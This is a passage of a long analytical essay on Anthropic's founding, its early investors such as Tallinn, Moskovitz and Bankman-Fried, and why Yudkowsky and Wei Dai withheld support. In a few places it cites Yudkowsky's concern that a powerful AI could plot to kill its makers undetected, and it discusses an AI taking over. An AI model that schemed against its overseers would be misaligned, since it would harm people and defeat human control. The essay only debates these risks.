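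The other founders' jobs were just as mixed. Daniela Amodei and Olah worked on the safety side, while Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish worked mainly on GPT-3 or scaling laws. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, made the point that nobody from the Reflection team joined Anthropic. Other LessWrong users accepted this but thought it gave the wrong impression of how many safety-minded people had left OpenAI.

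"Former leaders of safety at OpenAI" accurately describes some of the founders' jobs but is a poor summary of what the group had done. The founders did not hide their other work. When Daniela Amodei described the team in the 2022 interview, she named GPT-3 as its first achievement. The misleading description seems to have come mostly from other people, who kept the part of the story they found reassuring.

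The argument needs founders who will put safety first when it conflicts with building a stronger model. Their years in safety research show that they understood the danger and cared about it, but they still went ahead with GPT-3, a very large model. If you accept that safety research needs large models, that decision is consistent and may even be reassuring, since they knew how to build what they wanted to study. Otherwise, it is the best available evidence of how they would behave with their own company.

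### One organisation or several

Amodei contrasted Anthropic, which had about 35 employees in March 2022, with safety teams inside bigger companies. At Anthropic, safety was supposed to guide every decision. He told the Future of Life Institute that trust and common purpose were "enormous force multipliers". For example, he said that researchers who share an aim can give computing power to whichever project serves it best, instead of fighting over it as researchers with different aims do.

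This is plausible, and what the founders later said about OpenAI helps explain why they valued it. But the argument holds only if the gain to Anthropic is greater than the loss to the places its people left. OpenAI replaced some of them. One LessWrong user listed Jan Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo among the people concerned about alignment that OpenAI had hired since the split. Amodei and Olah were harder to replace, and a newcomer could not have had Amodei's authority over research.

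Carlsmith listed other drawbacks in 2025, when Anthropic was much larger. If most people who worry about AI work for one company, they may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it. Any mistake the company makes then affects a large part of the field. He joined anyway, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on this point.

A related argument is about staffing. If everyone who fears advanced AI refuses to work at frontier labs, the labs will hire people who fear it less. Losing some good candidates will delay the models slightly, but on this view the delay won't make up for having the models built by people who are less likely to look for danger or to object when they find it.

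The argument works only if the worried researchers are fairly easy to replace as engineers and hard to replace as a source of caution. OpenAI carried on after Amodei's group left, which suggests that a boycott by a few dozen people would not have stopped it. But a LessWrong user had heard that Amodei took two of its four best engineers. If that is true, a few people mattered a great deal to the pace of progress, and their refusal to build might have delayed it more than the argument assumes. As for caution, Amodei had directed OpenAI's research and, by his later account, still couldn't determine its decisions on governance and releases. A worried junior engineer would presumably have had less say.

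The staffing argument also supports Anthropic less directly than it seems to. If people worried about AI risk improve whichever lab employs them, some should stay at OpenAI and DeepMind. Gathering them in one company leaves the other labs with people who worry less. Supporters can reasonably answer that people with little influence at OpenAI would have real control at Anthropic. But that answer depends on how much they could have achieved by staying, and the founders were not neutral judges of that.

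Carlsmith addressed the same question for his own career. He thought someone could do good safety work even at a company that did more harm than good overall, so he didn't need to settle whether Anthropic was good for the world before joining, though he thought it probably was. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that this comparison is misleading unless you also imagine what all of its staff would be doing instead.

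### The cost in time

LessWrong users were arguing about safety-minded labs before Anthropic existed. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an older post, recalled that people worried about superintelligence had called for work on AI's goals before anyone rushed to increase its power. The post argued that if anything useful could be done about the risk now, OpenAI made things worse. The same reasoning applies to any new competitor, because useful work takes time and another lab trying to build powerful AI leaves less time for it.

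Several labs were already competing when Anthropic was founded, so it may have added less pressure than OpenAI did when it became a rival to DeepMind. But it may have added more than most new labs would, because it started with the people who built the leading model.

How much the lost time matters depends partly on how fast safety research is growing. In Thomas and Eli's survey, Thomas expected the field to grow exponentially until general AI arrived, so that most of the work would happen shortly before then. For this reason he usually disliked work that improved capabilities, even if it did more to help safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of safety research done per year doubles every two years. If a new lab makes general AI arrive a year sooner, the field loses 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29 per cent, of the research it would otherwise have finished before general AI arrived.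 If the lab brings the date forward by only a month, the loss is about 3 per cent. A good lab might well make up for a loss of 3 per cent, but 29 per cent would be very hard to replace.

The calculation treats all research as equally useful, which supporters of Anthropic would dispute. If the most important problems show up only in advanced models, an extra year of research before those models exist is worth less than an extra year afterwards. The safety field may also be growing because people have noticed AI improving, in which case slower progress in AI would mean fewer new safety researchers. These are reasons to value early delay less than Thomas did, though not to dismiss it. They also give a lab that has reached the frontier a strong reason to slow down there.

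When Anthropic posted its essay on LessWrong in 2023, some readers worried that the company was speeding up AI progress. One thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, the "two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were doing this by racing each other. Another defended Anthropic, saying it deserved credit for restraint because it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A third suspected that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about a Claude demo, but gave this only about a 30 per cent chance. Anthropic's defender agreed that competitors might learn from a model its makers kept private, and wrote that the best way to avoid speeding up AI was to build nothing, the next best was to build in complete secrecy, and the worst was to release a model with a lot of publicity.

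Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing safety methods are mostly sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and persuade the world to stop. The company planned to spread its work across all three.

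Someone at Anthropic told LessWrong readers that the staff's views averaged to roughly equal odds for each scenario, and that a 33 per cent chance of the pessimistic one would be "absolutely terrifying". This person said the company's research nevertheless focused more on the optimistic scenarios at the time, because it could make the most progress there. For example, it might raise the chance of things going well from 20 to 30 per cent.

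The reader who wanted Anthropic to stop and study GPT-4 objected to the portfolio approach because a company can divide its researchers between scenarios but has to choose one speed at which to build larger models. Scaling quickly is fairly harmless if alignment is easy and could be disastrous if alignment is nearly impossible. Anthropic said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed, so it could not count on learning in time which speed was right.

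## Why Tallinn, Moskovitz and allied donors invested

In early 2021, Dario Amodei was looking for investors to pay for large models. He approached Jaan Tallinn, among others, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's retelling of a Forbes article. Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' demand for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, which would explain why they went to donors like him.

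None of the first investors seems to have published a full explanation at the time. Tallinn gave his in 2025, and Moskovitz gave a shorter one in 2026. Both men were recalling their reasons after their shares had multiplied in value and they had heard years of criticism.

### The first investors

Anthropic named five investors in its Series A announcement and added "and others". The table compares them with the investors Anthropic named in its Series B of April 2022. A dash means Anthropic did not list the investor.

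| Investor | Series A, 2021 | Series B, 2022 | Link to AI-risk giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led | Invested | Major donor |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invested | – | Major donor, mainly through Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Invested | Invested | Itself a grant-maker |
| James McClave | Invested | Invested | None known |
| Eric Schmidt | Invested | – | Not a central figure in 2021 |
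| Sam Bankman-Fried | – | Led | Donor to effective altruist causes |
| Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh | – | Invested | Colleagues of Bankman-Fried |

Tallinn co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. When the Future of Life Institute recorded the friendly interview with the Amodeis in March 2022, one of its co-founders was therefore an investor in Anthropic. Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A LessWrong commenter calculated that the fund's listed grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn replied that about half of his philanthropy was not on that list.

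The Center for Emerging Risk Research is a grant-making organisation with roots in effective altruism. It later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures, the name used in the EA Forum's wiki entry on Anthropic. It has reportedly also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned that advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Any profit an organisation like this makes on shares can fund its grants.

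Schmidt knew Dario Amodei personally before he invested in Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that Schmidt dated Cami Clark for three years from 2011. She began dating Amodei in 2014, introduced the two men and later married Amodei. Schmidt visited the couple's apartment in 2018, three years before Anthropic was founded. His spokesman declined to comment on the record for the article. His long acquaintance with Amodei is enough to explain his investment, so the investment is weak evidence that he shared the other backers' fears.

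People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars and owned 1 per cent of Anthropic in October 2026. That stake would have been worth about $17.6 billion at the close of the company's first day of trading in November, though Nolan reports that the company's total value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion.

McClave's reasons for investing are less clear. Anthropic named him without describing him in both rounds, and he does not seem to have explained his decision publicly.

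These investors bought a substantial part of the company. Osmonbekov cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic was worth $461 million at the time. The Series A investors together received about 27 per cent of the shares if that figure includes the $124 million of new money, or about 21 per cent if it doesn't.

### Bankman-Fried came a year later

According to Tallinn, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did not take part in Anthropic's first funding round, although many people remember Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, as an original backer. Tallinn was commenting on a long critical post on LessWrong from September 2025, which had listed the early investors as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. He wrote that FTX had bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, "after the company was well on its way". The writer agreed that the post had confused the two rounds, and revised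 it.

Anthropic's own announcements support Tallinn's account. The company did not name Bankman-Fried among its investors in 2021, but in 2022 it named him as the leader of its $580 million Series B. Ellison and Singh, who also invested, held senior jobs in his businesses. By Tallinn's figure, FTX supplied about 86 per cent of the round, or four times the total raised in the Series A.

The mistake matters because Bankman-Fried later went to prison for stealing his customers' money. He had no part in the decision to start Anthropic, but he paid for much of its early growth. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, an EA Forum user asked who would control Anthropic if FTX were liquidated. The Anthropic shares carried no votes, so a buyer could not have used them to control the company.

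### Tallinn's policy

Tallinn set out his reasons in the same comment thread. Critics often ask him why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He described his policy, roughly, as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that anyone who wanted to improve on it should take three things into account:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have gone ahead without him.
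- The amount he gives away depends on how rich he is.
- His giving is needed more if AI progresses faster.

Tallinn wrote that without him, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought the founders would have raised the same amount, perhaps on better terms. If he is right, his money added little to the harm of speeding up AI. The evidence on whether he is right comes from how other investors later behaved.

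His other two claims are about the good he could do with the profits. The last one is less obvious than it looks, because it gives a donor a reason to buy AI shares even if they are no better an investment than anything else. Take a donor with $10 million who thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Shares in an AI company would be worth $40 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. An ordinary fund would be worth $20 million either way. Both investments return $20 million on average. But suppose that a dollar spent on safety does twice as much good when progress is fast, because there is less time and more to do. If we count a dollar in the slow case as one unit of good, the shares produce 40 units on average and the fund produces 30. (All of these figures are invented.)

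The reasoning is similar to buying insurance, which pays out when you need the money. Investing this way might therefore appeal to someone who hopes AI will progress slowly, because he has more to spend if it progresses quickly, even though he loses money if it doesn't.

The calculation assumes that buying the shares does not affect how fast AI progresses. If the investment makes fast progress more likely, the donor is helping to cause the emergency he is saving for. So the argument for hedging depends on Tallinn's first claim, that the founders would have found the money anyway.

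It also assumes that the donor can sell the shares in time. Another commenter asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, and how likely he was to do so before AI transformed or destroyed the world. Tallinn did not say whether he had sold anything. He answered that his difficulty selling such holdings was "a big constraint" on his philanthropy, and that his policy therefore "does not work too well" if advanced AI arrives very soon. This is a serious weakness, because he says that is when the money is most needed.

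Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should help, although early shareholders often cannot sell for some months. By then Forbes was describing Tallinn as a billionaire because of the company.

### What worried Tallinn

Tallinn called one version of the objection to his policy fair "from the FDT perspective". FDT stands for functional decision theory, in which you choose as though you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. Tallinn said he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about how policies would work for people like him instead of judging each act alone.

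Each investor in a group can truthfully say that the company would raise its money without him. But if all of them then invest, they have funded the company together, and none of them has asked what would have happened if they had all refused. Tallinn noted that his policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, so there was such a group here, even if it was small.

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer who had turned down a chance to invest, thought Tallinn was conceding too much to decision theory. Dai suspected that hardly anyone's choices are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, because people differ in how they feel about risk, how they like to give and how far they trust others. He relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics instead. But the practical worry doesn't depend on functional decision theory, because wealthy people who know each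 other can talk before they invest. The critical post's author thought they should have coordinated to keep another company of this kind from getting started.

Tallinn said the risk that investing would signal approval of the company "definitely" gave him pause. He recalled "a call with nate & eliezer on this topic around that time", meaning Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He did not report what either man advised, or say whether the call came before he had decided. If his memory is right, he had considered the objection around the time he invested, rather than first hearing it from critics in 2025.

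The post's author also asked Tallinn whether he often invested in companies that he thought might do more harm than good, and suggested that, if so, he could publish his concerns beforehand to tell engineers thinking of working there what to watch for. Tallinn replied that such concerns are extremely rare outside AI. He thought this was the main reason so many venture capitalists dismiss existential risk from AI, since they have spent their careers assuming that start-ups are good for the world and don't treat AI as an exception. He did not take up the suggestion to publish his concerns, though doing so would have taken little effort and made his investment look less like approval.

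He was also unsure whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition. He wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks", referring to not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad, and said that the people who allocate his fund's grants often argue about it. When he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest in Anthropic, he didn't see it as "obviously better", but he allowed that the difference might not have appeared yet.

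"Not obviously worse" is a modest defence of an investment that had done extremely well. It could be enough for Tallinn because he thought he was deciding who would own part of the lab, not whether it would exist. Otherwise it would be an odd standard for someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, since an investor with that belief might want some confidence that a new lab would make things better.

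Tallinn has since become more alarmed. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said that AI was helping to build more AI and that this process "needs to stop". He would let people keep using existing models during a moratorium on training. He cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

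### Moskovitz's stake

Moskovitz has said less about his reasons. In a statement to The New York Times, he said that he and Tuna had put money into the company "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. The article appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and Jacobine (2026) reproduced a long extract on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

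We know from this what he wanted the investment to achieve, but not how he expected it to work. He could have hoped to pay for research nobody else would fund, to influence the company from inside, or to give OpenAI's more cautious staff somewhere to go. People separately dispute what he understood about Anthropic's plans for the frontier. According to the Times, Moskovitz had given money to OpenAI in its early days and fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and Anthropic "was supposed to be different."

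Moskovitz also had better access to Anthropic than most shareholders because he was a board observer. He could attend board meetings, ask questions and give advice, which fits his stated aim of promoting safety. But he had no vote, so he could not have stopped the directors from racing other AI developers.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times that they did this so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He would not name the nonprofit, so it is impossible to check where the money will go. By giving up their claim to the profits, the couple have still gone further than Tallinn is known to have gone, since he has promised in general terms to spend his profits on safety.

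In a hostile post on X in September, Bass (2026) claimed that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic shares belong to the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures Foundation. He valued them at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The second figure would be about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, which is a plausible size for the stake. Nobody speaking for the couple has confirmed the figures or the foundation's name.

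### Open Philanthropy's part

The evidence suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic themselves, although people sometimes attribute the investment to Open Philanthropy because the couple were its main funders. In 2021, Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor but did not mention Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz told the Times that "Cari and I" had invested, and their spokesman described the shares as the couple's until they gave them away. Anthropic's list also included the words "and others", so there may have been an unnamed investor, but there is no sign that it was Open Philanthropy.

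Open Philanthropy mainly recommended grants, most of which Good Ventures paid. Grants earn no return and usually go to charities or universities. Anthropic was a company selling shares, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given it a grant. If Bass is right about where the shares are now, the distinction between grants and investments has mattered less since 2025, because profits from Anthropic could fund grants that Open Philanthropy, under its new name, recommends.

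The personal ties were much closer than the financial ones. They began at OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. On its web page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its leader, Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. His ties to the Amodeis, who would co-found Anthropic, were therefore public four years before its launch.

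Karnofsky was also open about the marriage in an early 2022 blog post that discussed Anthropic's first papers. He said he had read the papers he was recommending partly because of personal connections. Another of the papers came from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Karnofsky told readers he sat on its board. He did not mention money in that post, though readers could have guessed that a co-founder would own shares. In later writing about AI policy, he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

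Luke Muehlhauser also linked Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. He had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI governance grants, and he sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 with a vote, which Moskovitz did not have. For a time, he helped oversee a company in which his employer's main funders held shares and whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive.

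According to the LessWrong post that Tallinn corrected, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. If that is true, Moskovitz took advice about a company from the husband of one founder and brother-in-law of another. He presumably knew this, since Open Philanthropy had published the relationship, and could allow for it. Karnofsky knew the founders far better than an ordinary adviser would have, which made his opinion of them more informed but also made it very hard for him to be impartial.

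### Did the investments compromise the donors?

People usually object to conflicts of interest because they can lead someone to make a bad decision for personal gain. Moskovitz and Tuna have a good answer to this objection because they gave their shares away. Tallinn's answer is weaker because he has kept control of his money, but he was spending large sums on AI safety before Anthropic made him richer.

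A second complaint is harder to answer because it concerns the people Tallinn and Moskovitz fund. The two donors pay for much of the research and campaigning on AI risk, including work by people who might want to criticise Anthropic, and they have more to give if Anthropic does well. A researcher who depends on their grants might hesitate to criticise the company, even if no donor would object.

Bass makes this complaint in an extreme form. He argues that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders' wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, and he says METR is on Anthropic's payroll. That doesn't follow, because a shareholder's grant is not a payment by the company, and a shareholder who fears a catastrophe has reason to pay for honest tests. Bass also accuses Anthropic and its allies of promoting fear of AI to gain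 control of regulation. The donors' public statements fit this badly. Someone protecting his shares would be unlikely to say that AI training should stop, as Tallinn did, or to ask Anthropic on the day of its listing to slow down, as Moskovitz did.

But both men said these things after the company had become very successful, and the complaint is partly about what people didn't say earlier. The LessWrong post's author told Tallinn that investing in a company can make it socially harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn agreed with the author's point about endorsement and did not dispute this one. The amount of criticism that went unwritten would be hard to measure, but Larks's 2021 remark about conflicts too confidential to disclose suggests that the problem was already familiar by the end of Anthropic's first year.

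The donors could reduce the conflict by selling the shares and putting the money into something unrelated to AI, but they would lose the hedge that Tallinn's policy is meant to provide, because their wealth would no longer rise if AI progressed unexpectedly fast. A donor who follows his policy therefore has to keep a financial interest in AI companies during the years when independent criticism of them matters most.

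## Why some declined to invest or endorse

Hardly anyone criticised Anthropic in public in 2021, whether or not they had invested. The main exception was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In early September he opened an online chat room to take questions about advanced AI from people he had invited. He let them stay anonymous, even to him, because he wanted to hear what they really thought. MIRI published an edited transcript in November, which appeared on LessWrong as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Wei Dai, the LessWrong writer who turned down Anthropic shares, also had doubts, but he says he did not mention his refusal in public until 2023.

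### Yudkowsky's mixed verdict

Yudkowsky wanted to try some machine-learning ideas of his own. He said this would take large projects, run by people he trusted, whose results would stay unpublished. No organisation seemed able to run them. When a participant asked which of these conditions Anthropic failed, he answered that the company "looks like it's a package deal". He would have been more interested if he could work with five particular people there on a project closed off from everyone else. He also doubted that Anthropic had time for him, or was interested in anything but "stack more layers" or something close to it. The phrase is a researchers' joke about improving a neural network by making it bigger instead of having a new idea.

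He did not mean that bigger networks would fail. He told the group he had been unpleasantly surprised that such simple systems could learn general skills, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. He expected somebody to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone before anybody knew how to control it. On that view, a safety company that mostly scaled its models would be advancing AI capabilities, which were already improving too fast.

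Yudkowsky's demand for secrecy came from the same fear. He imagined a system that became more capable whenever its owners gave it more computing power, and a long period in which nobody could give it much more without disaster. The owners would need that period to work on alignment. If other groups already knew most of the method, they could build the same system within months, and sooner or later one of them would give it too much power. He therefore thought that AI researchers used up some of the remaining time whenever they published. In his view, a public demonstration used up more time than a quiet internal result, a paper more than a demonstration, and a release of the code or the model more still. He thought that even unpublished ideas would leak from a company where 150 people knew them.

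He made most of these points about DeepMind, and Anthropic had not yet published any technical research. But his points conflict with Anthropic's plan to influence other labs by publishing its safety work, because other labs can't easily follow an example that is kept secret.

None of the organisations he discussed met his conditions. DeepMind would have had to create a sealed-off group inside the company. Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, had not shown that it could build anything like GPT-3. He was more worried about working with what was left of OpenAI, which he called "OpenAI-minus-Anthropic", because he thought openness was close to the worst possible strategy and many of the people who understood this had left. The label suggests that he counted Anthropic's founders among those people.

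He was also fairly kind about their intentions. In the scenario he expected to end the world, DeepMind would build general AI first and hold it back, and somebody else would build it a year later. If that was Anthropic, he could "maybe" see it holding back too. But within two years the technology would reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies, and one of them would not hold it back. He was warmer in a preface to the transcript, writing that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic "would rather coordinate than destroy the world". He added this after the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that people won't try to cooperate if they think it's hopeless. Because the preface was partly meant to encourage people, the "maybe" is probably the better guide to how far he trusted the company.

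Yudkowsky was just as divided about Chris Olah, whose interpretability research was among the best reasons to welcome Anthropic. He predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that when a dangerous AI arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in "layer 47" but still not know whether the system was plotting to kill them. Yet he called Olah exceptional for working towards anything important, and dismissed most of the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". His forecast was about interpretability at the time general AI arrives, so Anthropic's first papers, three months later, could not show whether he was right.

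Whatever Yudkowsky told Tallinn in their private call about investing, he did not call Anthropic's founding a mistake in this transcript or tell anyone to avoid the company. He even urged people who would rather not destroy the world to consider joining whoever was in front, if that person seemed to share their preference, and not to be "too picky". This advice could support the argument that Anthropic's founders should have joined DeepMind instead of starting another lab, but he did not make that argument.

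### Wei Dai turns down the shares

Dai gave his fullest account in 2025, in a LessWrong reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which appeared on the site at the end of August, proposes a model in which private companies build general AI and people around the world can buy shares in them. Dai objected that the plan would give a huge windfall to founders and early investors who, in his view, had made catastrophe more likely. He added that he had passed up an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round "to avoid contributing to x-risk".

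He was mainly worried that if he invested, people might think he considered another AI lab a good idea for safety, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He believed neither. He wrote that Anthropic had invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists to invest, "apparently to gain such implicit endorsements". Even a very small investment can influence others by making the investor appear to approve of the company.

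Dai considered a more flattering explanation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about existential risk to hold it to account, but he rejected it because of how the investment worked. As he remembers it, the small investors would have put their money into a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold the Anthropic shares. Its manager, who was not known for being very concerned about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic told him this was common among tech start-ups. He believed it, but he knew that some vehicles let their members decide how to vote, and Anthropic had not chosen that option.

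Votes would have given these investors little power anyway. At the $1 billion valuation Dai remembers, a $100,000 investment would have bought 0.01% of the company. He is right that the arrangement fits badly with a wish for oversight, but it does not show that Anthropic was collecting endorsements. If Tallinn is right that the founders wanted to limit venture capitalists' influence, they might have sought small, sympathetic investors and given them no votes for that reason. The founders may have wanted both the money and the approval.

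These memories are at least four years old. The $1 billion valuation is more than twice PitchBook's estimate for the Series A, so Dai may have misremembered the price, or Anthropic may have offered small investors a different one. A reader asked him for older evidence that he had refused because of existential risk and not because he expected a poor return. The request was reasonable, since people who miss a large gain might prefer to remember that they declined it on principle. Dai pointed to a 2023 comment, which he thought was his first mention of the refusal. He wrote it before most of the rise in Anthropic's value, which makes his explanation more believable, but well after he made the decision. Tallinn has also mentioned Dai's refusal, but he was relying on what Dai wrote.

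### Amodei's private document

Dai said he had based his opinion of Dario Amodei's safety views on "The Big Blob of Compute", Amodei's unpublished essay on the importance of scale, which Dai had read as a private Google document.

The document's date is uncertain. Roose dates it to 2017, while *What just happened?*, a 2026 LessWrong retrospective by a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, dates it to around 2018. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had held this hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so his memory of GPT-1 fits the 2018 date better. Dai had seen the document by 2019, since he says it was one of the main things that prompted him to write a post that year asking why so much discussion was happening in private Google documents.

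At the time, researchers were trying several routes to more capable AI. Some worked on robots, some treated reasoning as a separate problem from language, and others trained game-playing systems such as AlphaGo by trial and error. Amodei said on the podcast that his document was about all of these, not language models in particular. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still thinks the same seven things matter, including computing power and the quantity, quality and distribution of data. He compares his hypothesis to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight.

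Dai has not said what in the document put him off. Someone who accepts its main claim could conclude that nobody should add to these ingredients until alignment is much further along, or that powerful AI is coming soon and careful people had better build it first. Amodei acted more as if he believed the second. *What just happened?* recounts that he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, arguing that safety research needed stronger models. Its writer understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and that Paul Christiano had opposed the strategy of scaling for the sake of safety research. If so, one of the best-known alignment researchers of the time had objected inside OpenAI to the reasoning that Anthropic later used in public.

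Dai had better evidence than most people on the forums. But the document was about three years old when he had to decide, and outsiders cannot check whether he read it fairly because Amodei has not published it.

### The cost of refusing

Another LessWrong user later asked Dai whether he regretted his decision, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. (The 350-fold figure overstates the return, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares, which reduced early investors' percentage stakes.) Dai said he had no regrets, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund without worrying that they would do more harm than good. He wrote that well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example.

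Dai also gave the example of MIRI, which he thought should have been campaigning for a pause when it was trying to build a safe AI itself. Now that it does campaign for a pause, he worries that it is too confident that AI will have the wrong goals and pays too little attention to other dangers. If alignment turned out to be fairly easy, he thinks, the public could turn against the campaign while those other dangers remained. He had directed money or other resources to people before and often regretted it. To justify buying Anthropic shares and donating the profit, he would have needed to expect the donations to be "clearly net positive".

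Dai's answer directly challenges Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, which works only if the donor can find good things to fund. Yudkowsky had similarly told the chat in 2021 that more money did not obviously help because it just produced more low-quality work. But Dai's answer covers only the kinds of giving he discussed. He could have spent the profits on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention, where the chance of doing harm is much smaller. To reject that option too, he has to think either that his investment would have done real damage or that some profits are wrong to take no matter how he spends them.

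Dai acknowledged a more general problem with refusing. Some alignment researchers have hoped that people with better motives can keep up with a badly motivated AI by copying whatever it does to gain power, which they call strategy-stealing. Dai offered his own case as a counterexample, since buying the shares was an excellent way to become rich and influential, but he couldn't do it because he thought it was wrong. If everyone who shares his scruples refuses such investments, people with fewer doubts will have the money to spend on AI.

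One commenter thought he could have avoided this by investing and then saying publicly that he did not endorse the company. His investment would have been too small to matter, the commenter wrote, and the safety movement should avoid a "purity spiral". Another commenter argued that this would not have worked, because Anthropic would probably have shut a critical investor out of later rounds, and companies usually ask investors, at least implicitly, not to criticize them. The investor would also lose money by supporting regulation that hurt the company, and people would try to win him over to its side. This commenter still thought that at least one investor in Anthropic might have made the right choice.

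I find the point about regulation the most convincing of these, because it doesn't depend on how Anthropic would have behaved.

 An investor's interests change as soon as he owns the shares, even if nobody ever puts pressure on him.

Bostrom disagreed with Dai about the windfall. According to *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, he replied that people are not currently taxed for increasing existential risk, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for following the incentives that existed. He thought moral praise and condemnation were more suitable, and declining to invest is about the mildest form of condemnation.

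### The argument from precedent

Sceptics could also point out that people had already founded two AI companies for much the same reason. Scott Alexander described this history in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (also titled "Why Not Slow AI Progress?"), published on Astral Codex Ten on 8 August 2022, more than a year after Anthropic's launch. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy community that went to the same parties. He thought AI safety already worked like that because its supporters kept starting and investing in the leading AI companies.

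DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, so that nobody would need to race. OpenAI's founders also spoke of AI's dangers, but they probably started a race with DeepMind by founding a second company. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic as an even more careful alternative. Alexander wrote that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had "already pivoted to building the Torment Nexus", and that if it hadn't, it was probably only a matter of time. The Torment Nexus comes from an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the invention a science-fiction writer had warned against.

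If this history is right, we can infer little about how a company will behave from its founder's sincere fear of AI. Most of Anthropic's early goodwill was based on that kind of evidence. The argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. Each group can sincerely believe that the current leader is not careful enough, and each then gives the others a new competitor to worry about.

*What just happened?* gives the example of Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where the leaders had paid little attention to language models. He knew that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, though he could not say so, and he urged his new colleagues to do better. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. The retrospective also questions the standard defence that someone else would have built these systems anyway, because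 the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers worried about alignment, who were excusing their own work in the same way.

The precedents, DeepMind and OpenAI, were weaker evidence in 2021 than they seem now. There were only two, and nobody knows how AI would have developed without them. Anthropic's founders had also seen OpenAI change from the inside and could try to avoid its mistakes. But OpenAI had started as a non-profit partly to resist commercial pressure, so a sceptic had reason to doubt that a well-designed company structure would be enough. Some years later, a LessWrong commenter added Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, to the list as a fourth company.

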